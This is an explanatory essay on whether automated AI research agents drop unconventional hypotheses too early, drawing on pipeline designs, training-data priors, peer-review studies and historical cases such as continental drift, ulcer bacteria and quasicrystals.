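# Whether automated research agents would drop unconventional hypotheses too early

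## What it means to drop a hypothesis too early

A research agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools such as web search and a code interpreter, that carries out several steps of research without a person directing each one. It proposes hypotheses, chooses which to test, runs the tests and decides what to abandon. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, and used the results to revise the probability of each one.

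Today's agents get most of their hypotheses from a language model that learned about a field largely from its publications, which mostly record what the field already accepts. An agent might therefore prune an unconventional hypothesis before it gets a fair test. Pruning a hypothesis means removing it from further consideration, whether by rejecting it, ranking it low or giving it no more resources. A hypothesis is unconventional if most of the relevant literature contradicts it, ignores it or treats it as improbable. Most such hypotheses are presumably wrong, and an agent that kept them all would make little progress, so pruning is a problem only when it happens too early.

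### One cycle of an automated pipeline

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, is a convenient example. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) treats it as the most visible system of its kind. It does machine learning research, where every experiment runs on a computer. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe each step of its research process in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

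In the ideation step, a person names a subfield, and the language model searches academic databases and writes a growing list of research directions, each with a rationale and an experimental plan. This is the first point where an idea can be lost, because the model may never propose it. Later steps in the pipeline can't make up for that, and there is no record of the loss.

The second way to lose an idea is through a low score in the next step, filtering. In the version of the system that starts from human-written code, the model scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and the software discards any idea too similar to a published paper. Other pipelines use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's AI co-scientist compares hypotheses in pairs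 and ranks them with an Elo-style rating, as in chess.

Filtering hypotheses makes sense because, as Ding and colleagues point out, an unsound one can use up an entire experimental run before anyone notices the flaw. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) also argues that, under mild assumptions, spotting clearly ineffective proposals is easier than picking the best one. That is reassuring only if the model doesn't mistake good unconventional ideas for clearly ineffective ones.

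Once testing starts, the more open-ended version of The AI Scientist arranges its experiments in a tree. Each node holds a plan, the code and the results, and can run for at most an hour. At every step the system picks several nodes to extend. With a preset probability it picks one that crashed and tries to repair it. Otherwise it works "best first", using a language model to compare the candidates on performance, training behaviour and the quality of their plots. This rule for choosing nodes, called a search policy, leans towards exploitation (spending effort on the option that looks best now) over exploration (spending effort on uncertain options to learn about them). An idea can therefore be lost in a third way, by passing the filter but getting a middling score and no further experiments before the budget runs out.

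The fourth happens at revision. The experiments run through four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove components to see which of them matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks one node to seed the next, "effectively pruning less promising research avenues", as Yamada and colleagues put it. One bad result at the wrong moment can end work on an idea, whether the hypothesis is false, the settings were poor, or the code didn't implement the idea. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures. The system repairs crashes and can repeat experiments with different random seeds, but code that runs without errors and tests the wrong thing can get past both safeguards.

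Finally, the system writes a paper and an automated reviewer grades it. The whole process takes from several hours to more than fifteen. The team also pruned by hand, picking the most promising outputs at each stage before submitting three of the papers to a workshop, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold.

Newer pipelines keep the same filters but move some of them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an agent chose its own question within a broad area. Five runs produced 77 candidate questions and five papers. The scoring rule rewards novelty and unpredictability, and it caps the "non-obviousness" score of the model's first three ideas at 2 out of 5. Designers can evidently make a filter favour unusual ideas. Idea generation is harder to fix with a rule. During development, two runs of the same model produced seven matching pairs of candidates,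 although neither run could see the other's list.

### When dropping an idea is a mistake

An agent drops a hypothesis too early when one more test would have been worth running, given the evidence available at the time and what else the agent could have tested with the same budget.

A hypothesis is dropped too early if, on the evidence available at the time, the expected benefit of testing it was greater than the effort required. Suppose a decisive test takes one day, and the hypothesis would be worth fifty days of work to a laboratory if true. If it has a one in a thousand chance of being true, the test gains a twentieth of a day on average, so skipping it is sensible even if the hypothesis later turns out to be true. At one in ten, the average gain is five days, and skipping the test is a mistake whether or not the hypothesis is true. People who judge these decisions only by the outcome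 will therefore misjudge a sensible skip when the hypothesis proves true and a mistaken one when it proves false. Stories of vindicated outsiders are also weak evidence because people tell them only when the outsider was right, and nobody keeps a matching list of ideas that looked just as odd, were dropped just as quickly, and were wrong.

Whether an agent drops a hypothesis too early depends on how likely the evidence makes the hypothesis, not on the agent's own estimate. An agent that gives a hypothesis one chance in a thousand when the evidence supports one in ten will skip the test, and given its estimate, that decision is correct. Much of the worry about research agents concerns this gap between their estimates and the evidence.

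Mistakenly dropped hypotheses are hard to detect. Researchers tend to discover a false positive, a false or fruitless hypothesis that they kept, because they go on testing it and building on it until something fails. But when they reject a true or fruitful hypothesis, which is a false negative, they stop collecting data on it. Schweinfurth and Frommen (2024), in *Beyond the null*, note that the danger of publishing false negative findings has received little attention compared with false positives. *The Long Way From α-Error Control to Validity Proper* goes further, claiming that false negatives are often the more serious problem in behavioural science.

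Automated pipelines add to the difficulty because they mostly report their successful candidates. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that, across 200 trials, the second version of The AI Scientist overwhelmingly reported the candidates with the best training and validation scores. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems and found that only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Fujimura is an exception and released the records, including the reasons for discarding candidates. Even with a complete list of discards, someone would still have to test the ideas that the agent judged not worth testing in order to count the false negatives.

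### How training produces a consensus prior

A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing new evidence. A language model acquires something like a prior in its first round of training, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. If a thousand papers attribute a disease to one cause and three attribute it to another, the model learns that sentences naming the first cause are more probable. The training objective does not distinguish a claim that many laboratories confirmed from one that many authors copied. The result is a consensus prior, which is the probability a model gives a hypothesis before testing, as shaped by the literature it learned from. The model starts from this prior but can still present the case for the second cause if asked, because it has also read the three dissenting papers. The consensus prior is also often right, because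 a field's consensus usually rests on evidence.

Some pipelines take the prior as an explicit input. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model how strongly it believes a hypothesis, given its own knowledge and the results of earlier tests, and tells it to "trust your prior knowledge when it is more convincing". In other pipelines, the prior implicitly influences every score and ranking.

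*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) shows that a model can miss the best-supported answer more often when a rival fits expected biology better. Models received reports from twelve fictional laboratories and had to identify which ones had mistakenly recorded increases as decreases. In every case the best answer satisfied 23 of 24 logical constraints, while a rival satisfied 22 but fitted expected biology better. Claude Opus 5 found the best answer in 27% of cases. Its success rate rose to 79% when the researchers reversed selected pairs of reports, which kept the logic the same but meant that biology no longer favoured the rival. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 65% to 77%, a difference that chance could explain.

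The two answers differed by only one constraint, and a scientist with good reason to trust the biology might also have picked the rival. Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the constraints is always better science. They also found that, when prompts asked the model to formalise the evidence, adding one sentence explaining that two laboratories had performed each experiment raised Claude's success from 44% to 92%, even though the biology still favoured the rival. Some apparent stubbornness may be a failure to notice which results belong together.

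The literature also omits most failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites one set of publicly funded social science experiments in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. It also cites figures showing that 96% of results were positive in standard psychology papers, compared with 44% in Registered Reports, where the journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the outcome. Part of that difference may come from authors choosing Registered Reports for riskier questions. The imbalance may be growing. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, across 39 million papers, the share that stated any null result fell after ChatGPT's release.

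Publication bias more directly makes models too confident in published ideas than biased against unconventional ones. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true. If psychology papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful and 36% replicate, the gap is 0.56. Chauhan estimates that a pipeline's retrieval, writing and judging steps could together multiply such a distortion by about 2.2, but the three multipliers behind that figure are assumed, not measured on any system. The paper's main example is a false positive, in which an agent revives ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, because it read the early successes and not the large failed replication. Similarly, in a mathematical model from *Publication bias and the canonization of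 false facts* (2016), many false claims become accepted as facts when negative results go unpublished, while true claims are seldom rejected.

An inflated estimate for an established idea makes unconventional rivals look like a poor use of budget. A model that has never read about abandoned attempts also cannot tell an idea that nobody tried from one that five groups tried and quietly dropped. It may therefore dismiss an untried idea too early, or waste effort on a known dead end. Lee says that the link from publication bias to errors by models is an argument that has not yet been tested.

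Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and produce preferred answers, can further narrow the range of answers it gives. Human annotators tend to favour typical responses even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to work cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), so a model trained on their preferences can learn to give typical responses. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this narrowing in Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and training data. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and compared their meanings. The two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the original model's diversity, while versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, kept 93%.

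Some of that loss is healthy, because part of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on one instruction-following test, compared with 38% on one coding test. The models were small, and none of the 15 tasks involved proposing scientific hypotheses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that answers can be too varied, depending on the model and the data, so post-training commonly narrows variety but does not always do so.

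### The worry and two replies

The best-known version of the worry comes from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. In *The Einstein AI model*, an essay from early 2025, Wolf expected AI to give us "a country of yes-men on servers", disputing a forecast that it would soon compress a century of discovery into five or ten years. Wolf had been an excellent student but became a mediocre researcher who found it very hard to question what the books said. Drawing on that experience, Wolf argues that great scientists are not scaled-up good students. Copernicus, for example, contradicted everything the scholars of the day believed by proposing that the earth moves, whereas current training rewards models for answering questions whose answers people already know. Fortune (2025) reported Wolf making the same case in June 2025.

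The essay's claim that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is now outdated. Ding and colleagues credit FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic checker, with real advances in mathematics. But Wolf expected impressive proofs and did not count them as paradigm shifts. The relevant claim here concerns the ideation stage of the pipeline, where Wolf predicts that models will rarely propose ideas that go against their training data.

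In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extend the worry to the later steps. They accept that a model can combine ideas from distant fields, but doubt that it will propose ideas that directly contradict its training text or hold on to a result that seems impossible. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Colleagues were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. They write that a statistical model would probably have discarded the finding. This is conjecture, and the example is awkward for their argument because human experts tried to discard the finding too.

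One reply is that human science also drops good ideas too early, and perhaps does so more often. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) compared grant applicants and found that the best of those rejected performed highly on citation measures in every discipline. Yamada and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Their automated reviewer rejected 17% of the papers that a 2025 conference had accepted. When an earlier conference sent the same submissions to two human committees, one committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other accepted. The automated reviewer was also more likely to accept papers that the conference had rejected, at 52% against 17% for the humans. The two pools of papers differed, and the reviewers were judged against other reviewers' decisions rather than the truth, so the comparison provides little evidence about unconventional work in particular,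 though it does count against the assumption that an automated judge must be harsher.

Bisht and colleagues answer that research agents should be compared with science as a whole, not with a single scientist. When a researcher wrongly drops an idea, a rival with different training and hunches may pick it up. But if many laboratories consult models with similar priors, they may all miss the same idea. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the models are and how many people keep working without them.

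The second reply is that prior judgement matters less when testing is easy. If a test takes little time or money, an agent can try the implausible ideas along with the rest and judge them all by the results. Bisht and colleagues largely concede this for mathematics, where a program can check a proof within seconds. In materials science, by their account, a standard simulation takes hours and yields only a proxy for stability, and an attempt to make the material can take months. So the reply is strong in some fields and weak in others. Under the definition of "too early", easier testing also means that an agent should have tested more of the ideas it skips, so a filter designed for slow or expensive experiments has to loosen as testing gets easier. Easy testing also doesn't help with a hypothesis that the model never proposed.

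## Neglected theories and how human reviewers treat novel work

Human scientists have sometimes neglected a promising idea for decades. The usual examples are continental drift, the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers, quasicrystals and, within machine learning, neural networks. All four turned out to be right or at least fruitful, but whether the early doubters were careless depends on what they knew at the time.

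### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. Their coastlines fit together, similar fossils and rock formations turn up on both sides of the Atlantic, and some temperate regions contain fossils and deposits typical of much colder or hotter places. The main rival theory explained mountains as wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth, but the historian Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, lists three findings that had refuted it by the early twentieth century. The folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians implied an impossible amount of shrinking. Gravity measurements showed that mountains float on denser material, an effect called isostasy, so continents could not collapse into ocean floor. Radioactive rocks were producing heat, which undercut the idea of a steadily cooling planet.

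Many geologists still rejected continental drift, especially in the United States. They asked what force could push a continent sideways, and pointed out that earthquake waves travel through the Earth as if it were solid and rigid. Some also objected to how Wegener argued. Philip Lake wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause", a remark reprinted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*.

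Oreskes attributes the rejection of continental drift to commitments that American geologists had formed before the debate began. They believed in weighing several hypotheses at once, and thought Wegener had started from a conclusion and looked for support. They had predicted gravity across the United States very precisely using a version of isostasy that drift seemed to refute. They also inferred past climates from fossils by assuming that the present is a good guide to the past, which is less reliable if continents move. Oreskes calls the standard explanation, that geologists rejected drift because it had no mechanism, false. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and that these currents carry the continents. Geologists read and cited Holmes widely, and now generally accept mantle convection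 as the cause.

In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed an alternative to continental drift, in which animals had crossed the oceans on narrow land bridges that later sank. The only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain. Another reason for the resistance to drift, according to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, was that few North American geologists had research interests in the Southern Hemisphere, so they weren't working on the questions that drift answered.

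The evidence that persuaded geologists of continental drift came from new instruments. In the 1950s, British geophysicists studying magnetism in old rocks found that the rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Either the poles or the continents could have shifted, but by the end of the decade measurements from India and Australia suggested that the continents had moved. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea and suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, a spreading sea floor should carry parallel stripes of opposite magnetisation. By 1966 scientists had found the stripes in data from sea-floor surveys, which the US Navy had funded for military reasons and not to test continental drift.

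In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia use Bayes' rule to ask whether the earlier rejection was rational. The rule starts with the odds that a hypothesis is true and multiplies them by a ratio for each independent piece of evidence. That ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability if it is false. Fano and Macchia set these probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1 for each of the climate evidence, the fossils and the matching rocks. Each ratio is therefore 9, and together they multiply the odds by 729. A geologist who first gave drift one chance in a thousand would then give it about a 42% chance, before counting the evidence against it. Fano and Macchia conclude that geologists in the 1930s could rationally have accepted drift.

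Their conclusion depends heavily on the value of 0.1. Someone who believed in land bridges would have expected similar fossils on separate continents whether or not the continents moved. If the value were 0.5 for all three kinds of evidence, the odds would rise less than sixfold, and the same geologist's final probability would be below 1%. So the calculation mostly shifts the disagreement to how well the alternatives explained the evidence.

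Philosophers also disagree about this. Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja hold that accepted physics gave scientists a positive reason to oppose Wegener. Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, objects that Weber and Šešelja infer the geologists' motives from the merits of the theory instead of from what the geologists did. Distinguished scientists were still rejecting Hess's version of drift at a Royal Society symposium in 1964. A survey covering the 1960s and 1970s found that geologists' acceptance of drift depended little on how well they knew the literature.

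*Rationality and Irrationality in the History of Continental Drift* (Šešelja and Weber, 2012) draws a more useful distinction, between pursuing a theory and accepting it. It argues that drift was worth pursuing in the early twentieth century, whether or not it was worth accepting. That seems right. Scientists in 1930 could reasonably withhold belief, but they shouldn't have dismissed drift as unscientific, because more fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere was possible and the potential gain was enormous. It's less clear how much time a more open-minded profession would have saved, since the magnetic evidence arrived only in the 1950s.

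### The bacterial cause of ulcers

Medical researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and many ridiculed it when it resurfaced. In the usual account, they abandoned it because of one flawed result. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Almost everyone then stopped looking for decades.

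Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this story against the literature in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*. They searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers published from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the letters "acid". Researchers had evidently lost interest in the bacterial explanation before Palmer published. The search covered only English-language papers in one database, but a few missing papers would hardly change such a large difference.

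Researchers had decent reasons to lose interest. Early in the century, two researchers had each blamed a particular bacterium, and others could not reproduce their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection began in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgically removing the infected tissue, which proved dangerous and impractical. Surgeons could also treat ulcers fairly reliably by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. But the failed replications were strong evidence only against the bacteria tested, and weak evidence against any others. In 1940 A. S. Freedberg and L. E. Barron had seen spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and had warned about the choice of stain. Hardly anyone followed this up, which is the strongest reason to think the field gave up too early.

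Two doctors in Perth, Australia, revived the idea. The pathologist Robin Warren noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979, and Barry Marshall, a trainee, joined him in 1981. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes how they nearly lost it again. Thirty attempts to grow the bacterium in late 1981 failed, partly because of faulty incubators and partly because the laboratory threw out culture plates if nothing was visible after 48 hours. In April 1982 a plate happened to stay in the incubator for five days over the Easter weekend, and colonies appeared.

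Marshall then studied 100 patients and found the bacterium in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. In January 1983 he submitted a report to a meeting of the Australian Gastroenterology Society, which accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his. Thagard thinks the initial disbelief made sense given what doctors believed. They thought stomach acid killed bacteria, and they had acid-reducing drugs that relieved ulcers, although the drugs didn't cure the disease and ulcers commonly came back. Marshall had also shown only a correlation, and the bacteria might have been moving into tissue that was already damaged. That uncertainty justified asking for a trial, but not keeping the result out of a meeting that accepted most submissions.

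Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer. Treatment trials provided stronger evidence. In one that began in 1985, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the infection and in 21% of those who had cleared it. Later trials addressed the objection that bismuth, one of the drugs in the treatment, might be healing ulcers in some other way. In 1994, eleven years after the rejected report, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

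Some of the early sceptics helped the theory gain acceptance. Martin Blaser, a specialist in infectious diseases, thought in 1983 that Marshall was a madman, but later became a leading researcher on the bacterium. David Forman, a cancer researcher, thought the claims were crazy but worth disproving, and eventually concluded that the infection is a major factor in stomach cancer. People sometimes test an idea because they want to prove it wrong, which a research agent would not do if it tested only hypotheses it considered likely.

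### Quasicrystals

Scientists resisted Dan Shechtman's observation for less than the 29 years that passed before his Nobel Prize. Crystallographers believed that every crystal was a regularly repeating pattern of atoms, and a pattern with five-fold symmetry cannot repeat in that way. They assumed that Shechtman had a twin crystal, which is two crystals grown together whose shared boundary produces strange diffraction patterns. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011), Shechtman had checked for twinning on the day of the discovery in April 1982 and found no sign of it, but the head of the laboratory gave him a textbook to read.

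John Cahn, the senior scientist who had invited Shechtman to the laboratory and who later co-wrote the paper announcing the finding, was one of the people who dismissed it. Cahn (2013), in *A celebration of the pioneering work on quasicrystals in France*, recalls that he saw only the five-fold pattern at first and took it for twinning. Work then stopped for two years. When Shechtman and a colleague, Ilan Blech, submitted a paper in 1984, the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected it, apparently for its limited appeal rather than its unorthodox claim. Gratias and Quiquandon (2019), in *Discovery of quasicrystals*, report that the referee found the subject too narrow for the journal's readers, and Cahn remembers the verdict as "boring metallurgy".

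Other researchers took up the work quickly once they saw all the data. Cahn read the rejected manuscript in August 1984 and changed his mind. He showed the results at a seminar, where they convinced the crystallographer Denis Gratias almost at once, because no row of spots in the patterns had the regular spacing that twins would produce. The new paper came out in November. Two theorists, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt, were already working on a model that gave nearly the same patterns, and they published it within weeks. High-resolution images from France in January 1985 ruled out twinning, and researchers submitted about 300 papers on the subject that year. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, kept insisting that these were ordinary twinned crystals, and most American crystallographers stayed away from the field for years. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography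 changed its definition of a crystal to include the new materials.

The two lost years are hard to justify. Twinning was a sensible guess for anyone who had seen one picture, but Shechtman had a fuller set of patterns from the beginning, and an expert like Gratias could examine them carefully in very little time. Cahn also points out that the rule about repeating patterns never followed from fundamental principles. Crystallographers came to treat it as a law after finding no exception in almost 200 years.

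Crystallographers had already seen exceptions without recognising them. After the 1984 paper, crystallographers around the world remembered similar patterns in their own work, which they had attributed to twinning, and went back through their old notes. Nobody in those laboratories had proposed the idea, and historians know about these missed discoveries only because somebody else published.

### Neural networks before 2012

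A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single trainable layer cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but Minsky and Papert suspected that extending their analysis to multilayer networks would be fruitless, an intuition they said others should check. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a way of working out how each connection contributes to the error, could train networks with several layers to learn useful features.

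Interest in neural networks fell again in the late 1990s. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall in *Deep Learning* that most machine learning researchers had given up on them and that computer vision researchers ignored them. A common objection was that training would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting that no small adjustment improves even though much better settings exist. This is rarely a serious problem with large networks. All three were on the winning side of the dispute, so their account is not neutral.

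A 2012 contest settled the matter for image recognition. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics processors for five to six days. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The doubters had a reasonable case on performance. In the early 2000s, collections of labelled photographs often held only a few thousand images, computers were much slower, and competing methods did well while being easier to analyse. A researcher who compared the options fairly at that scale might well have dropped neural networks for that task, and the results would have supported the choice. The doubters went wrong when they concluded that the approach could not work at any scale. Their worry about local minima was weaker, because many people repeated it as a general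 fact without testing it on large networks. The neglect was also never complete, since by the late 1990s a neural network system was reading more than 10% of the cheques in the United States.

### Claims that scientists were right to drop

In 1962 the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin reported that water condensed in very thin tubes was denser than ordinary water and didn't freeze or boil at the usual temperatures. Boris Deryagin's laboratory in Moscow took up the work. In 1969 American researchers published spectra in *Science* and proposed that the water molecules had joined into a polymer, which they named polywater. Critics suspected contamination. In 1971 Denis Rousseau showed that the infrared spectrum of polywater closely resembled that of human sweat, and by 1973 Deryagin had accepted that impurities explained the results.

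Scientists rejected cold fusion more quickly. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode produced more heat than chemistry could explain, and they attributed the heat to nuclear fusion. Physicists replied that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone in the room. Several well-equipped laboratories tried the experiment and failed to find the effect, and in November a panel of the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence for it. *Revisiting the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* (Berlinguette, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) described a research programme funded by Google that looked again for several years and still found no sign of the effect.

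When they were published, the claims about polywater and cold fusion looked a lot like the one about quasicrystals. Each contradicted something that experts considered settled, and each came from people with good credentials. But a French team reproduced the quasicrystal results within months, while the evidence for polywater and cold fusion got weaker as the experiments got better. Scientists dropped those two claims after testing them, so neither is an example of an idea rejected without a test.

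The remembered cases of neglected theories cannot show how often scientists misjudge unconventional ideas, because of survivorship bias. The record leaves out most of the outsiders who were wrong and any true idea that scientists dropped and never recovered. Radomski and colleagues describe prematurely abandoned hypotheses as quite rare, with Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers as the most prominent examples, but they can count only the hypotheses that scientists later revived.

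Suppose scientists consider 1,000 unconventional hypotheses, of which 20 are true. They drop 990, including 15 of the true ones, and later generations rediscover four of those 15. The scientists lost 75% of the true hypotheses, but only 1.5% of their decisions to drop one were wrong. Someone who knew only about the four rediscovered theories could not calculate either figure.

### Studies that measure how reviewers treat novelty

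Studies of peer review do better because they start from everything reviewers saw. But nobody knows which of the ideas were true, so researchers use scores, acceptances or citations instead.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) came closest to a controlled experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. In a real grant competition at a medical school, they randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 expert reviewers, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in earlier literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. In an earlier version of the analysis, each standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by about 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility accounted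 for less than half of the effect.

A penalty of that size matters most near the funding cut-off. A proposal that would have ranked at the 92nd percentile drops to roughly the 87th, so it loses funding if only the top tenth are funded but still gets it if half are. Because assignment was random, harsher reviewers can't explain the penalty. The reviewers may still have been right, since the experiment measured their scores and not whether the research would have worked.

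Journals seem to behave differently. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and 6,785 submitted in 2018 to 47 physics journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that papers rarely cite together. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth, and editors favoured novelty even among manuscripts with similar reviewer recommendations. The researchers scored conventionality separately, using the typical journal pairing in the reference list, and the most conventional fifth were 16.3 points more likely to be accepted than the least conventional fifth. A manuscript could score high on both measures, and the journals favoured new combinations within a familiar literature.

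This study is much larger than the grant experiment, but it is observational. Authors decide what to send to *Cell*, and those with an unusual project may submit only when the results are especially strong. The two studies' findings can also both be true. Grant reviewers judge untested ideas, while journal reviewers can see the results, and good results may make up for an implausible premise. A research agent's filtering step is more like grant review.

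Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004, of which 808 were eventually published somewhere. On the whole the editors and reviewers chose well, since the papers they rejected tended to get fewer citations. But the journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers in the group, and editors rejected 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

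That result is less damning than it sounds, because the three journals accepted only about 6% of the manuscripts, and random selection would have accepted about one of the 14 on average. The result suggests that the journals were good at recognising weak papers, but it doesn't show that they could recognise the very best. Citations also don't measure novelty, so some of the 14 may have been useful but quite ordinary.

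### Slow recognition, and ideas that nobody submits

Even after publication, novel work can take years to be recognized. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, studied the research articles published in 2001 and indexed in Web of Science, a large citation database. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. About 11% of papers made at least one new combination. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in their field over the first few years, but more likely to be over about fifteen years. They also appeared in less prestigious journals than expected, and their citation counts varied more, so they were at greater risk of having little impact.

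Anyone who judged these papers by their early citations would have undervalued the novel ones. Part of the delay in citations may be harmless, though, because readers in distant fields need time to find a paper and build on it.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that went almost unnoticed for many years and then became popular. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and measured how far the actual yearly citations fell below the line. For each year up to the peak, they divided the shortfall by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none) and added up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One with no citations for ten years and then a peak of 100 the next year scores 450.

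"Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science" (2015) scored more than 22 million papers on how long they went with few citations before a surge, and how large the surge was. It found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, so any threshold is arbitrary and there is no single rate. Long delays were more common than earlier work had suggested, but a high score doesn't always mean that an idea was neglected. Citations to one of the top-scoring papers, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis, took off around 2002, although statisticians had been using the method for decades.

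Other ideas may never reach a reviewer. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8%. These newcomers drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

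Few of the stars controlled journals or grant committees when they died, so outright blocking explains little of why outsiders had stayed away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure or to have expected a poor reception. The comparison is good evidence of cause and effect because the timing of a death has little to do with the state of a field. It cannot show how many good ideas were being held back, since some newcomers may have moved from other topics where they would have done equally good work.

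### The human baseline

Human reviewers do not always penalize novelty, and research agents should be compared with how reviewers actually behave. In the best available estimate, untested proposals lose about 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty, while finished papers gain a modest advantage from it. An agent that marked down unusual ideas by a few percentile points would be behaving much like a panel of medical researchers.

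These figures do not cover ideas like Wegener's. The studies define novelty as an unusual combination of keywords or references, so they can count a paper as novel when it contradicts no one and miss a paper that contradicts its whole field but cites the usual sources. No study here measures how often reviewers reject hypotheses for conflicting with accepted results, so the human baseline for such hypotheses consists only of case histories. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by having scientists rate machine-written hypotheses, or by giving models historical episodes with the names removed.

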